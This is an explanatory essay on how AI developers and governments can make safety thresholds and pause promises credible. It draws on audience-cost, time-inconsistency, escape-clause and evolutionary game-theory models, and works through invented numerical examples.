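# Credible commitment to AI safety thresholds when public support is uncertain

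## What a safety threshold promises, and why the promise is hard to keep

In AI policy, a safety threshold is a stated level of AI capability or risk at which a developer or government promises to act, for example by tightening security, narrowing a release or halting training. Companies began to publish such thresholds in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to set out theirs in safety frameworks, documents that list a developer's thresholds and what it will do at each. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into law, but most of the promises remain voluntary, so their force depends largely on whether anyone would punish those who break them.

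### One threshold, worked through

Such promises are usually if-then commitments: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea in 2023, worked through one case in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that gave patient, interactive advice to anyone who asked would end the shortage of expertise.

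Karnofsky defines the "if" fairly precisely. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep experience in the field. A model reaches the threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

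Once a model reaches that point, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove the refusals added in training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development as soon as warning signs appear.

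Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has reached this threshold, because it would involve asking amateurs to build and release a weapon. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as exam questions in biology. A low score shows that a model would make a poor adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would make a good one, so the tests become less conclusive as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers either saw early warning alerts go off or could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. Another company, or one of the same companies under more financial pressure, could decide that similar results didn't require those safeguards, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its word.

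### Thresholds, red lines and pauses

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that whoever makes the promise says they will not allow under any conditions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, divides red lines into forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, and forbidden behaviours, such as helping with a biological weapon even when a user instructs the system to. A developer may go past a threshold once it has done what the threshold requires, but better safeguards do not make crossing a red line acceptable. Red lines are therefore simpler to state than thresholds, though not always simpler to enforce. The essay acknowledges that "power-seeking" by an AI system must be defined in much more detail before anyone can test for it, whereas a ban on a system copying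 itself without human approval refers to identifiable acts.

A pause promise is a promise to stop training or release until the required safeguards exist. Keeping it would cost a company more money than any other commitment in a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share, but the wording varies a great deal, and many of these promises let a company continue without breaking them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to scale up its models outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the level it calls "critical". Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only where its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so an equally dangerous model from a competitor might release Meta from its duty. xAI wrote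 that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had a clear policy for pausing development. The best four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

### The commitment problem

Clear wording would still leave a commitment problem, because a company can benefit from making a promise and later benefit from breaking it. Suppose a company pledges to pause if one of its models can guide Karnofsky's novice before the safeguards are ready. The company gives up almost nothing when it announces the pledge, because no model is close to the threshold. The pledge attracts job applicants who care about safety, reassures cautious customers and earns some goodwill among officials. Two years later, the company's testers report that the newest model has reached the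 threshold. The safeguards need another six months, and two rivals are three months behind.

If the company waits, both rivals will probably release comparable models first and take some of its customers. The dangerous advice may become available anyway, perhaps with weaker protections. The company has already benefited from the applicants and goodwill that the promise attracted, so it has little more to gain from keeping its word and still stands to lose customers.

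The managers may have made the promise sincerely, and they can now argue with some reason that a careful company in the lead is safer than a careless one. That argument makes the problem unusually hard to solve in AI, because safety can be used to justify both making the promise and breaking it.

The gap of a few months is realistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called this delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the company's own pause that September had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that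 OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Both companies have an interest in making their restraint look like a sacrifice, so these statements are weak evidence of how much the delays hurt them, but better evidence of how the people who must keep such promises see their position. The likely result across the industry, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, is that when one developer weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

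One response to this difficulty is an escape clause, which lets the promisor suspend a promise under stated conditions, usually with some penalty. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments might lapse if a developer that ignores them comes close to building more capable models. On its own, such a clause could make the promise meaningless, since in a close race some rival is nearly always near that point. The draft wording from METR that he cites makes the clause harder to use. A company that carries on must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe and that it should be held accountable for the decision, which few managers would do lightly.

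Some promises should also change. Karnofsky warned that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Outsiders therefore have to distinguish revisions prompted by new evidence from those prompted by a rival's product launch, even though the company will describe both the same way.

### Who can make the promisor pay

An audience here is any group that can reward or punish whoever makes a promise. An audience cost is the penalty the group imposes for breaking a public promise, apart from its view of the policy itself. A voter who never wanted a pause may be glad to see training resume but still trust the minister less for breaking his promise, and only that loss of trust is an audience cost.

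| Promisor | Audience | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Customers | Move their contracts, or favour a supplier they trust |
| | Staff and job candidates | Resign, decline offers, speak out |
| | Investors | Sell shares, replace directors, sue over false statements |
| | Officials | Investigate, regulate, withhold public contracts |
| | Rivals | Match the restraint, or exploit it |
| Government | Voters | Remove it at the next election |
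| | Legislators | Hold hearings, withhold money, write the promise into law |
| | Allies | Withdraw cooperation, or join the limit |
| | Adversaries | Reciprocate, or stop doing so |

A promisor can use these audiences deliberately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the scholarship on costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or financial cost. Tying hands makes a promise credible by arranging to incur a cost only if the promise is broken, as when a company announces to customers and regulators that it will test every model. Sinking costs means incurring them at the outset, whatever happens later, as when a government builds expensive testing facilities. CSET adds instalment costs, which fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems, and reducible costs, which the promisor incurs up front and can partly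 recover, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret. A pause promise is mostly an attempt at tying hands, so it needs an audience that will notice a breach and care about it. Money already spent on security, by contrast, protects the model's weights whether or not anyone is watching.

A company's audiences can make conflicting demands on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive reports that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that competitors took an interest in the practice after a few candidates told them this was the reason. He has at times seen something similar with customers and the media. This is one executive's recollection, and it concerns rewards for good conduct, so it is weak evidence about penalties for breaking a promise.

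It is harder to predict how investors would react to a broken promise. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* puts at $81 billion, so public shareholders are a new audience for its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that the company had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Shareholders who bought for growth might welcome a broken pause. The same post reports that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay was announced, but concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Its stronger point is that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when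 training starts, so no audience could detect a breach and punish it.

Rivals' actions also affect how much a company loses by keeping its promise. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Such agreement means a company would lose less by pausing only if each company believes the other will actually wait.

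### Three ways to outrun domestic consensus

Governments answer above all to voters, so the strength of their promises depends on domestic consensus, meaning broad and stable agreement on a policy among a country's voters and main parties. A government can promise more than that consensus supports in three situations.

Sometimes a majority opposes the limit. For example, a government may have promised to hold back a medical AI system that most patients want. Breaking the promise would please more voters than it angered, so any audience cost would have to outweigh their relief. Publicising the promise more widely would only tell more people about a limit they dislike. The government can try to persuade them, or narrow the limit to dangers they do recognise. It can also make the promise to a different audience, such as an ally, but a candidate at the next election could easily campaign on dropping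 a rule that most citizens reject.

Support may instead be broad but weak. Large majorities tell pollsters that they favour a limit, but few would change their vote over it, and fewer would notice if it were breached by interpreting a test result generously. Since these people already favour the limit, what they need is for breaches to be easy to see. That requires a threshold in plain terms, results published on fixed dates, and someone whose job is to report breaches. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators for this kind of work. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with almost as much access as an employee. Their findings help only if they reach people who can act on them, such as journalists, legislators or an opposition party looking for an issue.

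In other cases the public firmly supports the limit but those in power do not, perhaps because the office has changed hands or its holder has changed course. In the United States, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* recounts, Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. This took only the president's signature. Winning over more voters achieves little until the next election. Keeping the promise requires a safeguard that the executive cannot remove: a statute that only the legislature can repeal, a court, or a regulator with its own mandate. Supporters have to put these safeguards in place while they still hold power, even though they often seem least necessary then.

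Companies face the same three situations, with customers and staff in place of voters. Customers may resent a delayed product, or they may approve of caution but never ask whether the company practised it. Or staff may care a great deal while the board does not, in which case a rule the board cannot quietly amend constrains it more than a resignation would.

### What evidence can settle

Deciding which of these situations applies, and whether a given promise would survive it, takes several kinds of evidence. Formal models from international relations set out the conditions under which a public promise should bind. They show which assumption the result depends on, but they don't measure the size of an audience cost. Survey experiments can estimate it by showing randomly assigned groups either a leader who broke a promise or one who did the same thing without having promised anything, then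 comparing the approval ratings. However, respondents give up nothing by expressing disapproval on a questionnaire.

Historians and political scientists study threats and treaties in which leaders could lose office and sometimes a war. These cases are a selected sample, because leaders tend to avoid public promises that they expect to break. The record therefore contains few such promises, which are the cases that matter most here. Opinion polls help to distinguish support from opposition, but they are much worse at distinguishing firm support from support expressed out of politeness.

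The evidence most directly about AI is also the most recent. Counts of company pledges show how often firms did what they said, but keeping an easy pledge doesn't show that a firm would keep a hard one. Case reports follow individual promises until they became hard to keep, and often rely on the promisor's own account. Legal texts set out what a court or regulator could demand, which may differ from what they demand in practice. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, in part because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

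## Formal models: when a public promise binds

To model a promise formally, a theorist names a few people, states what each wants and in what order they choose, and works out what they would do. Economists and scholars of international relations built most of the models below to explain inflation, military threats and trade treaties. The models apply only partly to AI, but they show fairly precisely what must be true for a promise to bind someone who no longer wants to keep it.

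### Why sincere promises fail

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can choose the best available policy at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had bound itself in advance. In their simplest example, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. People would stay away if they believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees. But they can foresee that once the houses are there, it will make sense for the government to protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers later put up the levees.

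Two periods are enough to state the argument. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the benefit to society. X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond to policy. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. By the second period, however, x₁ is history, and a government choosing the best π₂ at that point will set

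∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The plan that would have been best from the start has an extra term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

This term is the effect of tomorrow's expected policy on what people do today. Once tomorrow comes, there is no longer any reason to count it. Unless the term is zero, the government will then want to abandon its best plan. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

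Kydland and Prescott's main case was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that promises stable prices is therefore tempted to raise inflation once people believe the promise. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation from the outset, so the country gets the inflation without any fall in unemployment.

In a pause promise, x₁ is what job applicants, customers and officials do in response to the pledge, and π₂ is whether the developer actually pauses. If these people reason like the public in the inflation model, they will discount the pledge as soon as they hear it, and the developer will gain very little from it. Amodei's recollection that recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices suggests that at least some of them do not reason this way, or that they believe something else will make the company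 keep its promise.

Hospitals and employers may build their systems around a model's expected successor, much as people build houses on a flood plain when they expect levees. Stopping the successor would then hurt them, and a government that had promised to stop it would find the promise harder to keep as more of them came to depend on it.

This problem does not require bad faith, and Kydland and Prescott insist that their policymakers are not stupid, evil or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that, surprisingly, the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. Domestic consensus is therefore not enough to make a safety threshold credible. The public could unanimously support a pause when the government announces it, then unanimously prefer to drop it once the drawbacks are visible and the early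 benefits have been received.

The remedy in the 1977 paper is a set of rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. One suggestion is that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Simple rules suit AI thresholds well, but slow procedures are more awkward. Tests for dangerous capabilities can go out of date in less than two years, so a rule that nobody can change quickly will sometimes keep an obsolete test in place.

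### Costs that grow in public

Slow procedures bind a government through law. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) asked what can bind a leader who faces no legal constraint but is being watched by people at home. He modelled an international crisis as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer. At each moment, the two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which rises as the public confrontation goes on.

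Retreat does a leader more harm the longer a public confrontation lasts, and this lets each side learn about the other's willingness to fight. On the first day, a leader who would never fight can talk exactly like one who would, because retreating would still do little harm. As the harm grows over the following weeks, some of the bluffers back down. A leader who is still standing firm after a long confrontation is therefore more likely to mean it, and the adversary can adjust.

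Leaders in Fearon's model still sometimes bluff, hoping the other side will concede before retreat becomes too damaging (Slantchev 2006, *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*). If both sides hold out too long, neither is willing to back down, and they fight a war that at least one of them never wanted.

In Fearon's model, once a crisis has begun, the publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect on which side backs down. That depends on relative audience costs, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

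With a safety threshold, as with a military threat, the speaker needs to say something that an insincere speaker would be afraid to say. But a leader who stands firm in a crisis may still win a concession, whereas a developer that keeps its promise has usually already received the benefits of making it. The developer therefore needs to face a larger audience cost than the analogy suggests, unless keeping its promise also brings a new benefit, such as a rival's restraint.

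Lock-in also occurs with safety thresholds. A minister who repeats a threshold at every hearing makes it harder to drop, even when new evidence shows that it is in the wrong place. With a strong audience, the limit then stays in force after it has stopped being useful. That is a much smaller harm than a war, but it gives a careful government a reason to avoid staking its reputation on the exact number in a test.

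### Paying later or paying now

A second model, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), compares tying hands through audience costs with sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops. Leaders in this model never bluff with either kind of signal, unlike in the 1994 crisis model.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment, which tying hands creates, from signalling, which sunk costs provide. Suppose a developer would gain 5 by breaking its promise to pause, and has already spent 20 on a secure data centre. The 20 is gone whether or not the developer pauses, so it would still gain 5 by breaking the promise. The spending may well persuade outsiders that the developer takes security seriously, since a careless one would have kept the money, but it doesn't stop the developer from changing its mind. A penalty of 6 for breaking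 the promise would, even though the developer pays nothing as long as it keeps its word.

Some actions cost money upfront and also make following through more attractive. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next and also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive relative to retreat. Early work on safeguards can have a similar effect. If the developer's data centre would shorten a pause from six months to one, the gain from skipping the pause might fall from 5 to 2, and a modest penalty would then be enough to make the developer pause. Slantchev also found that bluffing becomes possible again once an action has both effects, so expensive preparations do not prove resolve.

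The table gives one AI example from CSET for each of the four mechanisms. The last column follows from the logic of each mechanism and does not come from CSET.

| Mechanism | When the promisor pays | An example from AI | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A government votes for a limit on AI in a multilateral body | Few voters may know about the vote, or mind if the government reverses it |
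| Sinking costs | At the outset, whatever happens | A state sets up licensing and registration for AI algorithms | The expense is over by the time temptation arrives |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Data centres keep accounts of their AI chips | A new government or board can stop paying |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, with some of it recoverable | A developer invests in models that people can interpret | The more the developer expects to recover, the less the spending proves |

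Instalment costs deserve more attention in this debate. A chip-accounting scheme gives outsiders new evidence every month, so they can see if the promisor loses interest and stops. A pause promise may give them nothing to observe for two years, and then depend on a single decision made in private.

CSET warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that a signal can become costly by accident. Its example is American talk of "democratic AI", which may alienate partners who do not share democratic principles and invite charges of hypocrisy. A statement can therefore harm the promisor politically without making the promisor any more likely to act on it.

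### Why would an audience punish?

All of this assumes that somebody will punish a broken promise, and theorists soon asked why anybody would. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, explained the objection by comparison with poker, where good players sometimes bluff. A voter who wants a capable leader should therefore not automatically punish one whose bluff failed. Voters may even be relieved that the leader kept them out of a war. Similarly, a developer that drops its pause promise because pausing would have benefited only a careless rival can tell its customers that they should be grateful.

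Fearon gave two reasons why citizens would punish a leader who escalates and then backs down. One was that they care about national honour. The other was that citizens who could write a leader's contract in advance would include such a penalty, because it makes the leader's threats believable and so helps the country. Slantchev accepts that citizens might want this contract but denies that wanting it is enough to make them enforce it. Once the crisis is over, removing the leader will not change whether the threat worked. Citizens thus have a time-inconsistency problem of their own, because they would gain from being known to punish but may have no reason to do so when the time comes.

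Slantchev then asks when it would make sense for self-interested citizens to punish a leader. If they and the leader want the same things, he will have done what they would have done with the same information, so they have no grounds for punishing him even if it ends badly. If he cares more about the dispute than they do, they are more likely to punish him for taking risks than for retreating. They would punish a retreat only if they care more than he does about the damage from backing down, which Slantchev thinks is rare in foreign policy, or if they learn something bad about him from the retreat.

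AI may differ from foreign policy on the first of these points. The public could easily be more worried about dangerous models than a developer's board is, and it would then have its own reasons to object if the board abandoned a limit.

Smith (1998) took the second route in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*. In his model, voters cannot observe a leader's ability, but ability affects how a crisis turns out. An able leader expects to do well and so carries out his commitments. A leader who fails to carry them out reveals that he expected to do badly, and voters replace him out of self-interest, because they want somebody better. Similarly, an AI company that abandons a threshold may be revealing that its safeguards are late or do not work. A bank or hospital that relies on the company's products would then have reason to look for another supplier, whatever it thinks about promises.

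Critics found two gaps in this account. Schultz doubted that voters should think worse of a leader who made a commitment and failed to act than of one who never made one, since both have shown that they would rather not act. Slantchev noticed that nobody in Smith's equilibrium ever breaks a promise, because leaders who cannot deliver don't make any. Voters in the model therefore have no experience from which to judge a broken promise, and Smith has to assume that they would think the worst of the leader who broke it.

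Schultz put more weight on opposition parties. A government with weak support for war cannot easily hide this from a foreign rival if its opponents at home have an interest in revealing it, and a government with strong support becomes more convincing when its opponents agree with it. On this view, democratic competition makes bluffing harder even if voters never punish it.

In Slantchev's own model, politicians are a less reliable source of information. A leader inherits or adopts a policy whose quality he and the opposition can see but citizens cannot. He may repeal or continue it. If he continues it, the opposition may endorse it or dissent, and the leader may try to suppress the dissent, which lowers his own payoff. Citizens then see a news report that is right more often than not, and decide whether to keep him in office.

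Citizens can learn from the opposition's position whether a policy is good only in mixed regimes, where the leader can credibly threaten to suppress some dissent but not all of it. The opposition endorses everything if suppression is easy, and is free to say whatever might get it into office if suppression is very hard, as in a democracy. Democracies therefore have to rely on a source that does not want office, such as an independent press. The more accurate that source is, the less often the leader persists with a policy he knows to be bad.

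The finding about opposition parties depends on the harsh assumption that they want office first and good policy second, and that voters do not penalise them for false alarms. It is still useful when applied to AI companies. A competitor or campaign group that condemns all of a company's releases does little to help the public tell a real breach from a routine launch. An assessor who gains nothing from either verdict can be more useful, even if sometimes wrong. That supports the case for embedded evaluators, provided that the company they assess cannot decide which of their findings are published.

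Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, returned to Fearon's contract and worked out what it should contain. In their model, a country called Home can accept its present share of some resource or demand more. If it demands more, the other country offers a division or goes to war, and Home's leader can accept the offer or fight. Only the leader knows how likely Home is to win. The leader bears no more of the cost of war than the citizens do, and usually less. The citizens set the probability of keeping the leader in office for each of three outcomes: Home never started a crisis, started one and settled, or started one and fought.

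Under the best contract for the citizen, the leader is always less likely to stay in office after starting a crisis and settling than after leaving things alone, even though the citizen places no value on consistency. This penalty discourages her from making demands when her position is weak, so the other country has reason to take her demands more seriously. If the two sides' combined losses from war would be small, the citizen does better to make the leader more likely to stay in office after a settlement than after a war. If those losses would be large, he does better to punish settling more than fighting, which strengthens her bargaining position, and no war occurs.

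Applied to AI, the first result implies that audiences should be harsher on a developer that breaks a pledge to pause than on one that never pledged. Developers would then make fewer pledges, but outsiders could learn more from each one.

However, Ashworth and Ramsay do not fully answer Slantchev. The citizen in their model follows a rule fixed beforehand, rather than deciding at the end whether to punish, and she loses nothing by dismissing a leader because all leaders are equally able. A business that has built its software around a developer's AI model would lose a lot by leaving, and might stay even though it had sincerely meant to leave.

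### Adding up a divided audience

The models above mostly treat the audience as one person. Real audiences are divided, and some members will be pleased when a limit is dropped. The following illustration is not from a published model, and all its numbers are invented.

Let s be the share of the audience that wants the limit. These people impose a cost c on a promisor who drops it. The remaining share, 1 − s, rewards the promisor by r for dropping it. Everyone, whatever they think of the limit, dislikes inconsistency and adds a penalty i. The net cost of breaking the promise is then

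sc − (1 − s)r + i

and the promise binds if this exceeds G, the promisor's gain from breaking it.

With c = 10, r = 6, i = 2 and G = 5, breaking the promise costs 7 − 1.8 + 2 = 7.2 if 70 percent of the audience wants the limit. That is more than G, so the promise holds. If only half the audience wants it, the cost falls to 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, and the promise fails. The break-even share is 9/16, or about 56 percent, so under these assumptions a bare majority is not enough to make the promise hold.

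Only the penalty of 2 for inconsistency is an audience cost in the strict sense. The rest comes from what people think of the policy. Without the inconsistency penalty, the break-even share would rise to about 0.69. Survey experiments try to measure this penalty. If it turned out to be close to zero, a promise would add almost nothing to the protection that a popular policy already has.

Suppose someone outside the audience, such as a court or regulator, imposes a fixed penalty of 3 for breaking the promise. The break-even share falls to 6/16, or about 0.38, so the promise can hold even when a majority opposes it. The penalty has different effects in the three situations described earlier.

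| Audience | s | c | G | Cost of breaking | With an outside penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people oppose the limit | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 0.8: fails | 3.8: fails |
| Support is broad but weak | 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 2.3: fails | 5.3: holds |
| Support is firm, but those in power want to be rid of the limit | 0.7 | 10 | 9 | 7.2: fails | 10.2: holds |

Broad but weak support does worse here than an evenly divided public with strong feelings, where the cost was 4. A poll that records only how many people favour a limit would give the opposite ranking. The last row overstates how well the outside penalty works, because a government that wants to drop the limit may also be able to abolish the penalty.

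An outside penalty helps most when the promisor cannot tell how much support there will be. Suppose that support, s, is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.4 when the promise falls due. At 0.4 the promisor loses only 2.4 by breaking the promise, so the promise has an even chance of failing, and anyone deciding today whether to rely on it must allow for that. The penalty of 3 raises that loss to 5.4, and the promise then holds at both levels of support.

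Imperfect detection also weakens the limit. Customers who wanted the new model will reward its release whether or not they know that it broke a promise, but those who would punish the breach must first find out about it. If the chance that they find out is 60 percent, the expected cost at s = 0.7 is 0.6 × (7 + 2) − 1.8 = 3.6, and the promise fails despite comfortable majority support. In this example, better reporting would raise the expected cost more than a large increase in public support would. Certain detection at s = 0.7 raises it to 7.2, whereas moving s from 0.7 to 0.8 without improving detection raises it only to 4.8.

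The sum leaves out a lot. Audiences differ in power as well as number, so a few large investors may outweigh thousands of customers, and G tends to grow as the race tightens. The formula is mainly useful for showing which of these quantities someone would have to measure.

### Promises with a way out

In the models so far, the promisor can only keep the promise or break it. Trade treaties commonly offer a third option, the escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled such clauses in a repeated game where countries set trade barriers without knowing how much domestic pressure they will face in later rounds. A country under exceptional pressure, say from an industry in trouble, may temporarily depart from the agreement if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand.

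Rosendorff and Milner found that agreements with an escape clause last longer than agreements without one. They also found that such agreements are easier to reach, because the flexibility reassures states that the treaty does not permanently fix how the long-term gains are divided.

Another invented example shows why. Suppose a promisor loses 3 by keeping a promise in an ordinary year, 12 by keeping it in a bad year, and 8 by breaking it outright. Under a rigid promise, it keeps its word in ordinary years but breaks it in a bad year, because 8 is less than 12, and it loses whatever trust the promise had earned. Now suppose a clause lets it suspend the promise for a year in return for a penalty of 6. It still keeps the promise in ordinary years, because 3 is less than 6. In a bad year it takes the penalty, which is smaller than either 8 or 12, and resumes the promise the next year. If one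 year in ten is bad, its average annual loss is 3.3 with the clause and 3.5 under the rigid promise, which is one reason it might be more willing to sign.

The penalty for using the clause has to be between 3 and 8. Above 8, the promisor would break the promise rather than use the clause. Below 3, or with no penalty at all, it would suspend the promise every year, even in years when the promise is easy to keep, leaving the audience with a promise that never binds.

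Letting the promisor alone decide whether the year is bad does little harm when the price of using the clause is 6, because a promisor who would save only 3 by using it will not do so. The price therefore takes the place of an inspector. If the clause is free, the promisor's judgement is the only safeguard, and the promisor will claim that every year is bad. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study this problem in trade agreements. They assume that each government has private information about the political pressure it faces when the time comes to honour the agreement, so other countries cannot learn by asking whether a government is in real distress or just finds the agreement inconvenient.

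Some AI safety frameworks let a company loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. The theory suggests checking whether anyone other than the company decides that this condition has been met, and what the company loses by using the clause. The draft wording from METR that Karnofsky cites does impose a kind of penalty, through the admissions that the company has to make. Whether that penalty is 6 or 1 depends on how staff, directors and officials react, so it is partly an audience cost and shrinks when the audience stops watching.

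A trading partner can survive a year of higher tariffs, which the government can then lower, but a developer that suspends a safety threshold for a year may release a model that nobody can recall, or have its weights stolen. The years when a developer most wants to suspend a threshold are also likely to be the dangerous ones, because in a close race it loses more by waiting and is more tempted to skip tests. An escape clause for AI therefore needs to be narrower than one for trade. For instance, it might let a developer delay a report or continue training under extra security, but still ban release.

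### Promises that depend on rivals

Much of the gain from breaking a pause promise depends on competitors, so it matters whether they are making promises too. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with an evolutionary model, in which developers gradually copy whichever strategies seem to be doing well instead of calculating the best one.

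Two teams race towards a large prize, which takes about 100 steps to reach. At each step they also share a small income from the market in proportion to their speed. A team can take safety precautions, which cost 1 per step, or skip them and move faster (1.5 times as fast in most of the simulations). If the teams arrive together, they split the prize. A team that skipped the precautions suffers a disaster with probability p and then loses everything it has won.

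Suppose a careless team works v times as fast as a careful one, and the income along the way is small enough to ignore. Two careless teams reach the prize v times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. The pair therefore does better by being careful when (1 − p)v < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But a careless team that meets a careful one gets there first and takes the whole prize. Because of this extra temptation, carelessness spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v).

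With v = 1.5, the two boundaries are at about 0.33 and 0.78. Below the first, teams do better by skipping precautions, both individually and collectively. Above the second, the danger is great enough that teams choose safety unprompted. Between the two, the teams face a dilemma in which both would be better off taking precautions but end up skipping them.

Han and colleagues show that if a regulator punishes every careless team, and the punishment is effective and takes few resources, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where the teams would have done better without punishment. Punishing only in the dilemma zone would avoid this, but the regulator would need to know p, which nobody knows early in a technology's development.

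Their alternative is to let teams choose whether to promise. Before the race, two teams may agree to work safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept. A team that agrees and then cheats faces a sanction that reduces its speed. A team that openly declines faces none. In the version where the teams punish each other, five strategies compete:

- Some teams commit and keep their word, but leave it to others to punish cheats.
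- Others never commit but work safely anyway.
- A third group commits and cheats.
- Open risk-takers decline to commit and skip the precautions.
- Punishers commit, keep their word with a partner who also commits, and sanction a partner who cheats. When they cannot get an agreement, they skip the precautions themselves.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that imitate one another and occasionally try something new. At low risk, open risk-takers come to dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, punishers dominate and most of the population works safely. At high risk, most teams are careful without any agreement. The option to commit produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, and does not suppress risk-taking where it is beneficial. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanctions, although weaker sanctions improve safety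 less in the dilemma zone. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams go back to committing and cheating.

The model's treatment of teams that decline to promise is the part most relevant to a pause promise. Nobody sanctions these teams, but they fail to spread in the dilemma zone because punishers respond to a refusal by racing too, so declining gives a team no advantage. A developer that promises to pause only if its rivals promise the same is using this strategy, which works better in the model than pausing alone. But the strategy relies on a threat to skip precautions, and if a team does refuse, both teams skip them.

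That would be tolerable if, as the model assumes, a disaster only made the careless developer lose its winnings and harmed nobody else. The model's "low-risk" zone is therefore the range in which skipping precautions is good for developers. If a disaster could also kill members of the public, the range in which skipping them is good for society would be smaller, possibly much smaller, and the argument against punishing every careless team would be weaker.

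The sanctions are also underexplained. In the model, a team always knows which rivals cheated and can slow them down, but one AI company has few lawful ways to slow another. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's public reputation might serve as a sanction, but the model contains no voters or customers, so it can't show whether the public would notice or care. A legal contract, which they also propose, would rely on a court rather than public opinion.

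They also leave agreements among more than two developers to later work. An agreement that binds only if everyone accepts is reasonable for two companies. But with six, one refusal would release the other five, and the company most likely to refuse is one that is behind and hopes to catch up while the others wait.

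## Survey experiments: whether people punish a broken promise

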